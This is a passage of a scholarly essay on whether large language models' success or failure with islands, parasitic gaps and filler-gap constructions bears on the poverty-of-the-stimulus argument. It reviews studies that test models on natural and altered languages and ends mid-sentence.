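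Katzir anticipated such successes in 2023, writing that nothing would change if the next GPT, with more parameters and more data, acquired a given generalisation. He agrees that a suitable learner could acquire the grammar from a large enough corpus. His objection is that models and humans learn different things from comparable amounts of language. This position is consistent and follows from including the amount of data in the argument. But it gives up the broader premise that no domain-general learner could find the right generalisation from any amount of text. If LLaMA 3.2 really has learned these patterns, and nothing in its design favoured them in advance, it is a counterexample to that premise, regardless of how much text it was trained on.

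*Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (Katzir 2026), a lecture from January 2026, concludes in its slides, "So far, no challenges to linguistic theory". Its test cases were across-the-board movement, parasitic gaps and that-trace effects. The conclusion is broader than the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but it makes the easier kind of claim, that the models have refuted nothing. The smaller models' failures support that claim well for these three constructions. They give much weaker support to the claim that children must have an innate bias, because no experiment has yet shown that a better neutral learner would fail on the same text.

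## Whether a language model can stand in for a child at all

The arguments in the last two sections require different things of a language model, so an objection can defeat one without affecting the others. Wilcox and colleagues need a learner that acquires islands without language-specific help, whether or not it resembles a child. Katzir infers from the models' failures that children are biased, so he needs the models to resemble an unbiased learner rather than a child. Piantadosi goes furthest and treats the models themselves as theories of human language.

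### Models as theories of language

Katzir finds Piantadosi's claim surprising because engineers built language models to be useful. If such a tool explained human language, it would be as if building a new drone had accidentally solved an open problem about how birds fly. His main objections, which he later developed with the linguist Danny Fox, concern distinctions that people make but models don't seem to.

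Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is how well the speaker applies it. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Most people get lost in it, and linguists attribute this to limited working memory. According to Ziv and colleagues, the memory limit explains why the difficulty grows with each level of embedding and why it changes if the innermost noun is a pronoun. "John ate apple the", however, is bad because it breaks a rule of grammar.

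Katzir gave GPT-3.5 a sentence like the one about the mouse. It failed, and it failed again when he asked it to think a bit longer. He concluded that when a model misreads a sentence, its knowledge is at fault. This example is now dated, since Katzir himself noted that GPT-4 seemed to handle such sentences, and newer systems can often improve an answer by writing out intermediate steps first. The objection applies better to the networks in surprisal tests, which give each word a probability in a single pass, with no second attempt.

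The other distinction is between correct sentences and likely ones, which surprisal tests work around by comparing matched sentences.

Katzir also expects a theory of human language to explain why languages resemble each other. No known language has a word "gleeb" such that "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. The verb "outnumber" expresses this meaning. But to check whether "every boy smokes" or "most boys smoke" is true, we need to look only at boys, and words like "every" and "most" seem to work that way in every language. Piantadosi suggests that simplicity and efficient communication could explain the pattern. Katzir replies that the studies Piantadosi cites do not derive it, and that nothing in a language model would lead to it.

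These are serious problems for Piantadosi's claim, but they barely touch the case against premise 4, which needs only a learner that succeeds.

### The proxy view

Ziv and colleagues describe a more cautious position, which they call the Proxy View and attribute tentatively to Wilcox and colleagues. On this view, current models are poor theories of language, but their results indicate how some better theory would do, one with less built-in grammar than generative linguistics assumes. ("Generative" is the name of the tradition that Chomsky founded.) Ziv and colleagues compare the three kinds of theory:

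| | Generative linguistics | Models as theories | Proxy View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias towards language | Strong | Weak | Intermediate |
| Separates competence from performance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separates grammatical from likely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why some patterns are easier to learn | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column describes a theory that nobody has written down, so each "yes" in it is a requirement the theory would have to meet. A proxy would be useful even if the theory existed, because working out what a theory would learn from millions of sentences is very hard. Researchers can instead train a network on those sentences and see what it learns. Ziv and colleagues describe their article as a plea for supporters of the Proxy View to say which theory they have in mind.

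That is reasonable to ask of anyone who wants to explain how children learn, though it matters less for premise 4, where the network itself is the proposed counterexample. The missing theory is also a problem for arguments from failure. If nobody has described the neutral learner that GPT-2 stands for, we can't be confident that this learner would fail where GPT-2 does.

### Reasons to think the models tell us little

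Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, discuss an objection they find in several critics, that if a neural network can approximate any pattern, we learn nothing about English from its success with English. They explain the objection by comparison with Ptolemy, who predicted the motions of the planets with epicycles, which are circles that move along other circles. With enough epicycles an astronomer can reproduce any path, so the accuracy of the predictions was no evidence that planets really move that way.

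They list Chomsky among these critics. In a 2023 newspaper essay with Roberts and Watumull, he wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They also list a one-page paper by Rawski and Baumont, but Heinz and Rawski object in a commentary on the article that the paper makes no such claim.

The comparison with epicycles is fair if someone offers a network as an explanation of language. It is weaker as an objection to a claim about what a learner can acquire. An astronomer can fit epicycles to any path after observing it, but researchers test networks on sentences that were not in the training text. Infinitely many patterns fit the training text but predict different things about the new sentences. A learner that could represent all these patterns and favored none would do no better than chance. If a network does better, it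 must have some bias, and we need to know what that bias is.

Nobody knows this in much detail, which is the basis of a stronger objection. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reject the idea that networks are blank slates. They argue that engineers would not constantly tinker with a network's design if it made no difference. They cite Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), who trained several kinds of network on a small set of examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. LSTMs with an added attention mechanism and Transformers settled on the hierarchical rule. Convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, and LSTMs without attention settled on the linear one. Since the examples were the same, the difference must have come from the designs.

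This preference for hierarchical rules makes it hard to call transformers neutral, because nativists say children are born with the same preference. But it also somewhat supports Wilcox and colleagues, because if LSTMs and transformers have different biases, a shared bias is a less likely explanation for the two architectures' similar results on islands.

Kodner and colleagues also appeal to computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can achieve with a given amount of data and computing time. A learner that must be able to find a wider range of patterns needs more data, more time, or more helpful data. Piantadosi had cited a theorem by Chater and Vitányi about an ideal learner that can acquire any computable language. Kodner and colleagues point out that the theorem requires the examples to come from a process with a computable probability distribution, and the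 learner to perform calculations that no computer can carry out. They know of no equally broad result for a learner with feasible amounts of time and data. They conclude that feasible learning requires a restricted set of hypotheses, and that the mathematics firmly supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

The mathematics shows that a learner needs constraints, but not that the constraints must be specific to language. A learner that mostly looks for connections between neighbouring items is constrained, and the same constraint might serve it well with music. If the constraint turned out to suit every kind of sequence equally well, a nativist might not conclude from this evidence that it is specific to language. Premise 4 is about domain-general learners, which can have plenty of constraints.

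Other critics argue from how children learn. In another commentary, Bunzeck and colleagues describe a 2019 study of Finnish and Polish by Engelmann and colleagues. Children hear the second person singular ("you") very often, yet they produced the first person singular ("I") earlier and more accurately. A computational model followed the frequencies in its input and produced the second person first. Lidz and Howitt emphasise the order of learning. By 15 or 16 months, infants know which phrases go with a verb in simple clauses. They need this knowledge to link a word like "what" to a distant gap, which they can do a few months later. Lidz and Howitt think that language models cannot explain these steps.

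Wilcox also has reservations, noting in a commentary with Elissa Newport that children who hear inconsistent language produce a more regular version of it, which models often fail to do.

All this is a strong reason not to use a language model as an account of child development, but it matters less if the question is whether the words alone contain enough evidence for a rule. A network that learns the rule does so without information that children have, such as who is speaking and what that person is pointing at.

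### Flexible learners with soft biases

Futrell, a co-author of Wilcox's island study, and Mahowald accept that a learner needs biases but deny that these have to be strict limits on what it can learn. Statisticians long expected a model flexible enough to memorise its training data to do badly on new data, and as they made models more flexible, error on new data did fall and then rise. In the late 2010s, researchers found that the error fell again if they kept enlarging the model, a pattern called double descent.

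Futrell and Mahowald conclude that earlier theorists had confused which hypotheses a learner can represent with which ones it tends to choose. Large networks can represent absurd hypotheses, but training rarely leads to them because it favours simple ones. Children might likewise be able to represent grammars that no human language has, and still almost never arrive at one. A universal grammar that makes such grammars unlearnable remains possible, but children's correct generalisations are no longer enough to show that they have one.

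They give two examples of soft biases that networks seem to have and that suit human language. One is towards information locality, meaning that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. "Brown" predicts "box" better than "big" does, and English speakers say "big brown box", not "brown big box". The other is towards low sensitivity, meaning that small changes to the input seldom reverse the output. Human languages rarely have rules like "a word is well formed only if it contains an odd number of a certain sound", where adding one more of that sound would always change whether the word is well formed.

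Heinz and Rawski object that these soft biases are really hard ones. Any learner can compute only a fixed set of hypotheses, and a network's biases depend on its architecture and task, so in their view a "domain-general" bias is just a different sort of domain-specific one. In their published response, Futrell and Mahowald say that this makes the terms trivial, since every possible learner would then be domain-specific. I think Futrell and Mahowald have the stronger argument, because the original dispute was about biases that serve only language, and a bias that also helps with other tasks is not one of those.

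Futrell and Mahowald also describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) that shows a learning bias in neural networks. In the training text, an artificial corpus resembling English, the subject was always right next to its verb. The text therefore fit two rules, one in which the verb agrees with its subject and one in which it agrees with the nearest noun. The trained networks preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are", as people do. Because the text fit both rules, this preference must have come from the networks' own biases. The rule a network learns also depends on its training task. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues found that networks trained on a more realistic task learned the hierarchical rule from the same data.

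Futrell and Mahowald's conclusion is more modest than some of their critics suggest. They say that children's biases may well be innate, and perhaps specific to language, and that a form of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument still holds because networks need far more language data than children do. But they reject the inference that these biases must be narrow and absolute.

### Neutral learners and general ones

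Writers on both sides use "domain-general" and "neutral" interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. A network biased towards locality could be domain-general, because locality is useful in many kinds of data, and still not be neutral, because human languages also happen to be local.

A network that succeeds is a counterexample to premise 4 even if it has a helpful but general bias. But if it succeeds because of that bias, its success does not refute Lan and colleagues' weaker claim that people are not neutral, since the network is not neutral either.

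A hidden bias also changes how much we can infer about the text:

| | The network succeeds | The network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its design favours the pattern | Weak evidence that a neutral learner could find the pattern in the text | Stronger evidence that the text is too poor |
| Its design works against the pattern | Strong evidence that the text is rich enough | Little evidence about the text |

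If Lan and colleagues are right that the networks' biases are more likely to help than to hurt, the upper row applies, and the failures are more informative than the successes.

The lower row can apply even if a network can represent the pattern, because training may still be unlikely to find it. One example is a rule that accepts a string of zeros and ones only if it contains an even number of ones. The rule is as sensitive as possible, because changing any digit changes whether the string is accepted. A transformer can represent this rule, but only with settings so delicate that a small change to them produces a different rule. Training makes small adjustments and is unlikely to reach such settings. If a transformer failed to learn the rule from a million strings, that would not show that a million strings contain too little evidence.

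Parasitic gaps are a little like this rule, because filling the second gap changes whether the first is grammatical. Nobody has shown that the two are hard for the same reason, and LLaMA 3.2's success is evidence that they are not.

### Testing for neutrality with altered languages

A more direct test for bias is to train the same network on a real language and on an altered version that no human community would speak. If the network learns both equally fast, it has no useful bias toward the real one, at least for the feature that was altered.

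Researchers usually measure learning by perplexity on text held back from training. Perplexity is average surprisal turned back into a number of equally likely choices:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal per token, in bits)

An average surprisal of 5 bits per word gives a perplexity of 32, which means the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely words. A lower perplexity after the same amount of training means faster learning.

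The comparison is fair only if the altered text is no less predictable in principle than the original. Reversing every sentence meets this condition because the reversal can be undone. An ideal predictor of reversed English would give each reversed sentence the same probability that an ideal predictor of English gives the original, so any difference in perplexity must come from the learner. Random shuffling does not meet the condition, because a sentence of five different words has 120 possible orders, and choosing one at random can add up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits that no learner could predict.

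In the best-known test of this kind, *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. In one version, a fixed rule rearranged the words of each sentence according to its length. In another, an agreement marker appeared exactly four tokens from its verb. The models trained on possible languages reached lower perplexities in fewer steps than the others. Kallini and colleagues took this as a strong challenge to the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

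Researchers disagree about the size of the difference. In their commentary, Bowers and Mitchell say that only two altered languages were clearly harder for GPT-2 to learn than English, and that it learned several others almost as easily. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the original study, reply that every altered version was harder. Both statements can be true if some of the differences were small. Bowers and Mitchell are right to discount the hardest version, which consisted of random shuffles and so had no word order to learn. They also object to the version with a different rearrangement for each sentence length, because a learner has to master many word orders instead of one. This is a fair reason not to attribute the result to a preference for human grammar, since a general preference for simple rules would also produce it.

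Ziv and colleagues extended the test to Italian, Russian and Hebrew. They trained a small transformer on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and on altered versions of the same text. Where an alteration needed a marker, they put the marker in the unaltered text as well.

| Alteration | Comparison with the same language unaltered |
|---|---|
| The sentence runs backwards from a randomly placed marker | Altered English, Italian and Russian were harder |
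| The whole sentence runs backwards | Altered Italian was easier |
| The first and third words change places | The altered version was easier in all four languages |
| A marker comes three words after each verb, not directly after it | The distance made a difference in English, Italian and Russian, apparently in the expected direction |

The researchers also found that perplexity was higher for ordinary English than for fully reversed Italian, Russian or Hebrew. A cautious reader could object that this deserves less weight than the comparisons within a language, because the researchers replaced every word outside the 50,000 most common with the same placeholder. Russian has many forms of each word, so more of its text may have turned into placeholders, which are easy to predict.

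The result for swapped words is less dramatic than it looks. The swap leaves most of a long sentence unchanged, and perplexity averages over every word, so even a network with a strong bias against the swapped order might show only a small difference. Still, a bias towards natural word order should not make the altered version easier to predict, and the altered version was easier in all four languages.

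In a larger study, *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on nine languages and on versions of them made with six alterations. In most cases the network learned a language and its altered version equally easily, and in some it learned the altered version faster, including one altered version of English. They also tried a more lenient test, which was whether altering a language changed its learning curve more than switching to another real language did. Each real language's curve was closer to those of its own altered versions than to those of the other real languages. They concluded that GPT-2 does not systematically separate possible languages from impossible ones.

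People might not pass the same test. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues in which volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. In their commentary, Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same study for its finding that the brain handles possible and impossible rules differently. The evidence for a bias in children is better. According to Wilcox and Newport, experiments show that when children learn an invented language that violates common patterns, they change it until it fits those patterns, and models have a weaker preference for such patterns than people do.

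### What the altered languages add

If networks do learn natural languages faster than scrambled ones, that would support one empiricist argument but weaken another that often goes with it. An empiricist could explain the absence of scrambled languages by general biases, without innate grammar. But the networks would not be neutral learners, and their success with English islands might be partly due to their design.

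Now suppose GPT-2 lacks the bias, as Ziv, Lan and Chemla found in most cases. Bowers and Mitchell take this as proof that language models are bad models of human learners, and they are right if children do have the bias. But lacking the bias is an advantage for testing the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It makes the network a better approximation to a neutral learner, so its successes and failures are better evidence about the text.

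This holds only for the biases the experiments tested. Ziv and colleagues concede that reversing sentences is far from the patterns linguists usually study. A network could learn reversed English as easily as normal English and still, by design, favour one rule about gaps over another.

An altered language could test that as well. According to Katzir, no known language reverses the English rule for coordination by allowing a gap in one half but not in both. Researchers could build a version of English that does, give it as many examples of the reversed rule as ordinary English has of the real one, and train the same network on each version. In the altered version, "I know what the man bought the painting and ___ at the antique shop" would be grammatical, and the sentence with two gaps would not. If the network learned both rules equally well, its success with the English rule would have to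 come from the text. If it learned only the English rule, part of that success would come from the network itself.

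## Whether the failures come from the test sentences

A model can also fail because the test is badly built. Other researchers now treat the parasitic-gap scores that Lan and colleagues reported as an established finding. Yang and colleagues cite them as showing that models miss the exceptions to islands. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses them to argue that models trained on child-sized corpora do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. But all the scores come from one sentence pattern, and *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock, 2025) objects to how Lan and colleagues built it.

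### The ambiguity and its removal

In "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", the phrase "John's talking to" is supposed to be a noun phrase, like "John's letter to". But "John's" can also mean "John is". A reader can then take "who John's talking to" as the subject of "is going to annoy", meaning the person John is talking to. "Who" is awkward in this use, but "what" is fine, as in "I know what John is cooking is going to please you". On this reading, the sentence should continue with "you" rather than "soon", so the ambiguity can reverse which continuation is correct.

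Pistotti and colleagues find a similar problem in "Bob's intent to talk to", which is close to "Bob's intent on talking to", with "Bob is" again. They also complain that subjects like "Bob's decision to dance with" are more complex than the textbook examples, many of which have the parasitic gap in an adjunct. They compared GPT-2's scores on three sets of sentences:

| Test sentences | Number of sets | Direct preference | Difference-in-differences |
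|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Original without the ambiguous ones | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Newly written | 10 | 60% | 80% |

The filter removed 2,304 sets, exactly the number that eight of the template's 28 subject phrases produce. This is consistent with it removing the three phrases like "talking to" and the five with "intent to". Subtracting the results for the remaining sets from the full results shows that GPT-2 scored about 2 percent on the removed sets by direct preference and 58 percent by difference-in-differences. The ambiguous sentences were harder, which supports the objection. But GPT-2 still preferred the ungrammatical continuation in 93 percent of the remaining sets, so the ambiguity explains very little of the failure.

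### Ten new items

The large gain came with the new sentences, such as "I know who the story about ___ is likely to amuse ___ soon." Pistotti and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write these sentences following a detailed template and then checked them by hand.

Six successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate for GPT-2 on such sentences of anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). That whole range is well above 7 percent, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck, but it includes 50 percent, the score expected from guessing. For difference-in-differences, eight successes in ten give an interval of about 44 to 97 percent, which includes both earlier scores.

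The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the new template changed several features at once. It replaced "John's talking to" with phrases like "the story about" and used different verbs. It also changed the word compared with "soon" from "you", "us" or "Kim" to names only, such as "Anna" or "Leo". A name is usually much less probable than "you", so this change alone should raise the direct preference score.

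The original results limit how much using a name as the competitor could have raised GPT-2's success rate. "Kim" appears in a third of the original sets. Even if all of GPT-2's successes on the filtered sentences had been against "Kim", it would have succeeded in only 21 percent of the sets containing it. So GPT-2 usually preferred the ungrammatical continuation even when the competitor was a name. Some other change, perhaps the simpler subject or the new verbs, probably helped too.

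The same researchers wrote a larger set of items for their companion paper, *Exploring Gaps in the APS*. They generated 40 and excluded seven because verbs like "believed" cannot be followed by "who". On the remaining 33, GPT-2 scored 51.5 percent by direct preference and 87.9 percent by difference-in-differences. The second score has an interval of about 72 to 97 percent, so it is better evidence of improvement than the results on the ten items were.

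The direct preference score is harder to interpret. The ungrammatical continuations were now phrases such as "the campaign", and the researchers added up the surprisal of both words, while the grammatical continuation was a single adverb such as "severely". The extra word raises the surprisal of the ungrammatical continuation whether or not the model has learned anything about gaps. This gives the model an advantage on direct preference that difference-in-differences cancels out, yet GPT-2 still did no better than chance on direct preference.

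### How people rate these sentences

The complexity of the test sentences is a flaw only if people also have trouble with it. Lan and colleagues want to know whether models learn what speakers know. If speakers accept a complex subject with a gap in it, a model that has learned the same thing should accept it too.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment that Colin Phillips published in 2006. *The Real-Time Status of Island Phenomena* (Michel, 2011), a seminar handout on the study, reports that 51 undergraduates rated sentences on a five-point scale. They rated sentences containing "what the local campaign to preserve ___ had harmed ___" as highly as the version with only the second gap. They rated the sentences as highly unacceptable when the only gap was in the subject. When the subject contained a tensed clause, as in "the local campaign that preserved ___", the second gap helped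 but did not make the sentence fully acceptable.

"The campaign to preserve" has the same structure as "Bob's decision to meet", a noun followed by an infinitive, as do 25 of the 28 subject phrases in the original template. The ratings therefore count against the complexity objection. Complexity could still hide partial knowledge in a model, but it does not make the sentences unfair as a test of what people know.

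The match is imperfect because most of the original phrases end in a preposition, like "dance with ___". *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function* (2025) reports that nobody had yet run an experiment on parasitic gaps of this type, but predicts that people will accept them. The replacement phrases, such as "the story about ___", also end in a preposition. So the new sentences, which Pistotti and colleagues call more canonical, have less support from human ratings than the noun-and-infinitive structure they replaced.

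The original phrases without a preposition have a different weakness. "Call" and "meet" don't need an object, so "John's failure to call" can be a complete subject with no gap. "I know who John's failure to call is going to annoy ___ soon" then has one ordinary gap, and a model could assign lower surprisal to "soon" without having learned anything about parasitic gaps. Michel has a similar doubt about one of Phillips's examples, "What did the attempt to repair ___ ultimately damage ___?" He accepts "the car" as an answer even if the attempt was to repair the garage.

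Johnsen compared GPT-4's answers with expected scores of 5 for every grammatical sentence and 1 for every ungrammatical one, and did not collect human ratings. One of the sentences with an expected 5 has a parasitic gap in a tensed adjunct, "because you believed in ___". Phillips's students did not fully accept a parasitic gap in a tensed clause inside a subject. If tense has a similar effect in adjuncts, a score of 3 for Johnsen's sentence might be closer to English speakers' judgments than the expected 5.

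### Which criterion the argument needs

Ziv and colleagues rebuilt the templates with more vocabulary for their January 2026 version and sampled 10,000 pairs for each construction, though they kept "John's talking to" as their example. They used only direct preference, which they call extremely lenient, but a model may have to overcome a large difference in word frequency to pass. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* reports that in the original sentences, words like "soon" averaged 11.5 bits more surprisal than words like "you", which makes them about 2,900 times less probable.

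One of its examples shows how large the difference can be. These are GPT-2's surprisals, in bits, after "is about to bother":

| Earlier context | "you" | "soon" | Gap preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| who Bob's talking to | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
| that Bob's talking to Jennifer | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

The paper presents the −18.84 as evidence that direct preference is impossible to interpret here. But the model also fails by difference-in-differences, which gives −18.84 + 17.57 = −1.27 bits. The effect is in the wrong direction because the filler made "soon" slightly more likely and "you" a good deal more likely. Word frequency cannot explain this, but the ambiguity of "Bob's" might.

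Ziv and colleagues' results also suggest that frequency doesn't fully explain the failures. In their example of across-the-board movement, the competitor to "yesterday" is the name "Ann", and every model except LLaMA still failed on most pairs.

An argument for direct preference is that a speaker's knowledge of the rule involves more than a shift in expectations, while difference-in-differences requires only such a shift. Speakers find "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" ungrammatical, no matter how common "annoy you" is.

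Still, direct preference compares only two words, while the rule concerns all the words that could follow a gap and all those that could fill it. Suppose a model assigns a 95 percent probability to a gap after "annoy". If "soon" follows one gap in a hundred, its probability is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. If "you" accounts for a third of the objects when there is no gap, its probability is 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.017. The model fails, although it strongly favors the right structure. If it gave the gap a 99.9 percent probability, "soon" would have a probability of about 0.01 and "you" about 0.0003, and the model would pass. With these invented numbers, a model needs something close to a speaker's certainty to pass, so it can fail even if it has learned a good deal about the rule.

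Each side should therefore have to meet the criterion that is harder for its own claim. Those who say a model has learned the rule should have to show that it strongly predicts the gap when word frequency is controlled for, and those who say it has learned nothing about the rule should have to show that it fails the difference-in-differences test. GPT-2's results on the newer sentences meet neither criterion.

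### What a combined score hides

The idea behind difference-in-differences predates Lan and colleagues, whom *Exploring Gaps in the APS* credits with introducing it. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) had already combined the four surprisals into one score, which it called the wh-licensing interaction. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) dropped the score because it obscured which part of the link between fillers and gaps a model had learned.

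*Exploring Gaps in the APS* likewise prefers separate wh-effects. It tests sentences with and without a gap in the subject, and with and without a second gap after the main verb. GPT-2's average wh-effects, in bits, were:

| Subject | Gap after the main verb | Object after the main verb |
|---|---|---|
| With a gap: "the story about ___" | −2.61 | +1.32 |
| Complete: "the story about the politician" | −3.50 | +4.22 |

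The paper concludes that GPT-2 has robust knowledge of the principles behind parasitic gaps. All four effects are statistically significant and have the expected sign. But a model could produce these signs with a simpler rule, that "who" makes a gap after the main verb more likely, without connecting the two gaps.

After the filler "who", GPT-2 preferred a gap by an average of 4.72 bits when the subject was complete, but by only 2.17 bits when the subject already contained a gap, so the odds of a gap were about a sixth as high in the second case. The 4.72 is calculated from the other averages. The difference-in-differences averaged 5.17 bits, so the preference with a complete subject and no filler must have been 2.17 − 5.17 = −3.00 bits. Adding the filler to that sentence raises the preference by 4.22 + 3.50 = 7.72 bits, to 4.72.

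For a speaker, they should not fall, because a gap in the subject cannot satisfy the filler by itself and the sentence needs a gap after the main verb in both cases. GPT-2 seems to treat the filler as partly satisfied once it reaches the gap in the subject, as a learner would if it had only half learned that subjects are islands. The missing noun after "about" might also have disrupted its predictions more generally, but only further controls could establish this.

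### A decisive set of sentences

A better test would first collect human ratings of the sentences given to the models, including those with a preposition before the gap. It would vary the disputed features independently, so that "John's talking to", "John's decision to criticise" and "the story about" each occurred with the same verbs and with both "you" and "Anna" as competitors. Any verb followed by a gap would have to be one that requires an object.

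The competing sentences should also express the same message as far as possible, since Hu and colleagues show that probability otherwise reveals little about grammar. Researchers could, for example, fill the second gap with a pronoun that refers back to the filler, as Johnsen did with "it". They could also add up the probabilities of many words that signal a gap, and do the same for many words that begin an object, so that the result depends less on any one word. They should measure the rest of the sentence too, because a later gap can still make "you" grammatical, as in "is going to annoy you into avoiding ___".

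Each test sentence would need eight versions, with the filler, first gap and second gap each present or absent. Some sentences should have a tensed clause inside the grammatical subject, where people find that a second gap helps less. A model that had learned only that two gaps are better than one would treat these sentences like the others.

About 100 sets with independent vocabulary would be enough to measure a success rate near 50 percent to within ten points, and would be more informative than thousands of recombinations of the same few words. The test should include the models trained on Wikipedia and on speech to children. Pistotti and colleagues tested only GPT-2, which was trained on about ten lifetimes of text, so even a perfect score would not show that a child's input is enough. Their results also don't show whether the smaller models would still fail on better sentences.

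## Whether models learn a general rule or separate patterns

Most of the test sentences in this debate are embedded questions of the type "I know what ...". English also links fillers to gaps in other constructions, and these examples come from Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*:

| Construction | Grammatical | Ungrammatical: gap inside a relative clause |
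|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know what Mary bought ___ today. | I know what Mary bought the bag that carried ___ today. |
| Cleft | It is these snacks that Mary bought ___ today. | It is these snacks that Mary bought the bag that carried ___ today. |
| Topicalisation | These snacks, Mary bought ___ today. | These snacks, Mary bought the bag that carried ___ today. |
| Tough-movement | These snacks are tough to buy ___ here. | These snacks are tough to buy the bag that carried ___ here. |

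The four constructions look different and serve different purposes in conversation, but the same islands restrict all of them. Chomsky proposed in 1977 that a single grammatical operation produces all four. Other linguists describe them as separate constructions with their own quirks, but agree that they have much in common.

This matters for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument because some of these constructions are very rare. Children hear questions with "what" and "who" all the time, but hardly ever hear topicalisation. If a learner has one rule for all fillers and gaps, every such question is indirect evidence about topicalisation. A learner that stores a separate pattern for each construction needs direct evidence for each, and a child may not get it for the rare ones.

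### Common constructions and rare ones

In *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?*, Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin tested the Wikipedia and newswire LSTMs on the four constructions above and on comparatives, such as "Maryanne read more books this month than Alfred read ___ last month". They generated at least 1,200 sets of four sentences for each construction. A network passed only if it showed the expected wh-effect both at gaps and at objects, so a high combined score was not enough.

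Both networks did best on embedded questions and worst on topicalisation. They generally did better on clefts and comparatives than on tough-movement. This order correlated with how often each construction occurs in a parsed corpus of the *Wall Street Journal*.

We would expect this correlation from a learner that stores separate patterns, but with only five constructions it is weak evidence. A learner with a general rule might also do worse on rare constructions, because it still has to learn what a filler looks like in each. For example, "what" after "I know" is nearly always a filler, but a noun phrase at the start of a sentence is usually the subject, so "these snacks" is a poor clue that a gap is coming.

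Other early work on recurrent networks also suggested that models learn separate patterns. Chaves (2020) argued that LSTMs had learned filler-gap dependencies very imperfectly, and probably from surface regularities in the text. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020) found that recurrent networks were sensitive to the presence of a filler-gap dependency but had learned no abstract constraints that applied across constructions.

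### Training on one construction and testing the others

For a more direct test, Howitt and colleagues adapted the retraining method that Lan and colleagues had used on parasitic gaps. They added examples of one construction to the training text, retrained the network and tested it on the other constructions. The added examples should improve performance on the other constructions if the network has learned a general rule, but only on the added construction if it has learned separate patterns.

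They retrained the Wikipedia LSTM on its original 90 million tokens plus 864 new sentences. Half were clefts, and half were similar sentences without a filler, such as "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". The clefts made up about one in 7,000 training sentences. In a separate run, they instead added 864 sentences for topicalisation, half with a filler and a gap and half with neither.

The next table gives their estimates of the combined effect of filler and gap in sentences without islands. A negative number means the network links the filler to the gap, as English speakers do.

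| Tested on | Original network | With added clefts | With added topicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions | −0.91 | −0.95 | −1.13 |
| Clefts | −0.95 | −1.02 | −0.61 |
| Tough-movement | −1.89 | −1.88 | −1.87 |
| Topicalisation | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The network did not learn topicalisation from the added clefts, and the estimate moved further in the wrong direction. Howitt and colleagues conclude that the network learns each construction separately and that models of language acquisition need specific linguistic biases.

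The result is weaker evidence for separate patterns than it looks. The original network already linked fillers to gaps in embedded questions, clefts and tough-movement, so only topicalisation had much room to improve. But the network failed to learn topicalisation from 432 topicalised sentences, so we would expect it to fail with 432 clefts, even if it had a general rule.

The test words might explain part of the failure on topicalisation. After the added topicalisation, a filler did make a gap less surprising, as expected. But the network still assigned lower surprisal to "the cheese" in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week", although a filler should raise that surprisal. "Snacks" and "cheese" often appear in the same text, which could lower the surprisal of "cheese" regardless of what the network has learned about gaps. The filler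 "what" is not associated with food in this way. Howitt and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and its importance depends on how many of their items pair related nouns.

Islands gave a less tidy result. The added clefts contained no islands, but they changed the network's behaviour in three constructions:

- In clefts, the network became better at ignoring a filler outside the island. When an object filled the position inside the island, it still assigned lower surprisal to the ungrammatical sentence than to the grammatical one.
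- In embedded questions, the wh-effect at a gap inside an island was no longer distinguishable from zero, which is the correct result. Howitt and colleagues are cautious about it because they had far fewer test sentences for this construction.
- In tough-movement, the network got worse. The wh-effect at a gap was now as large inside an island as outside it.

So training on clefts affected other constructions, which should not happen if the network had learned completely separate patterns. The damage to tough-movement suggests that the constructions share something other than the island constraint, and Howitt and colleagues suspect superficial similarities between the sentences. They report one retrained network for each set of added sentences, so some of these changes could also come from differences between training runs.

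### Moving a filler from one sentence to another

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) examines the internal workings of the Pythia models, a series of transformers whose training data is public, to identify the mechanism behind their predictions. The main results come from the version with 1.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results.

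They tested seven constructions. For each one they wrote pairs of sentence openings that call for different next words:

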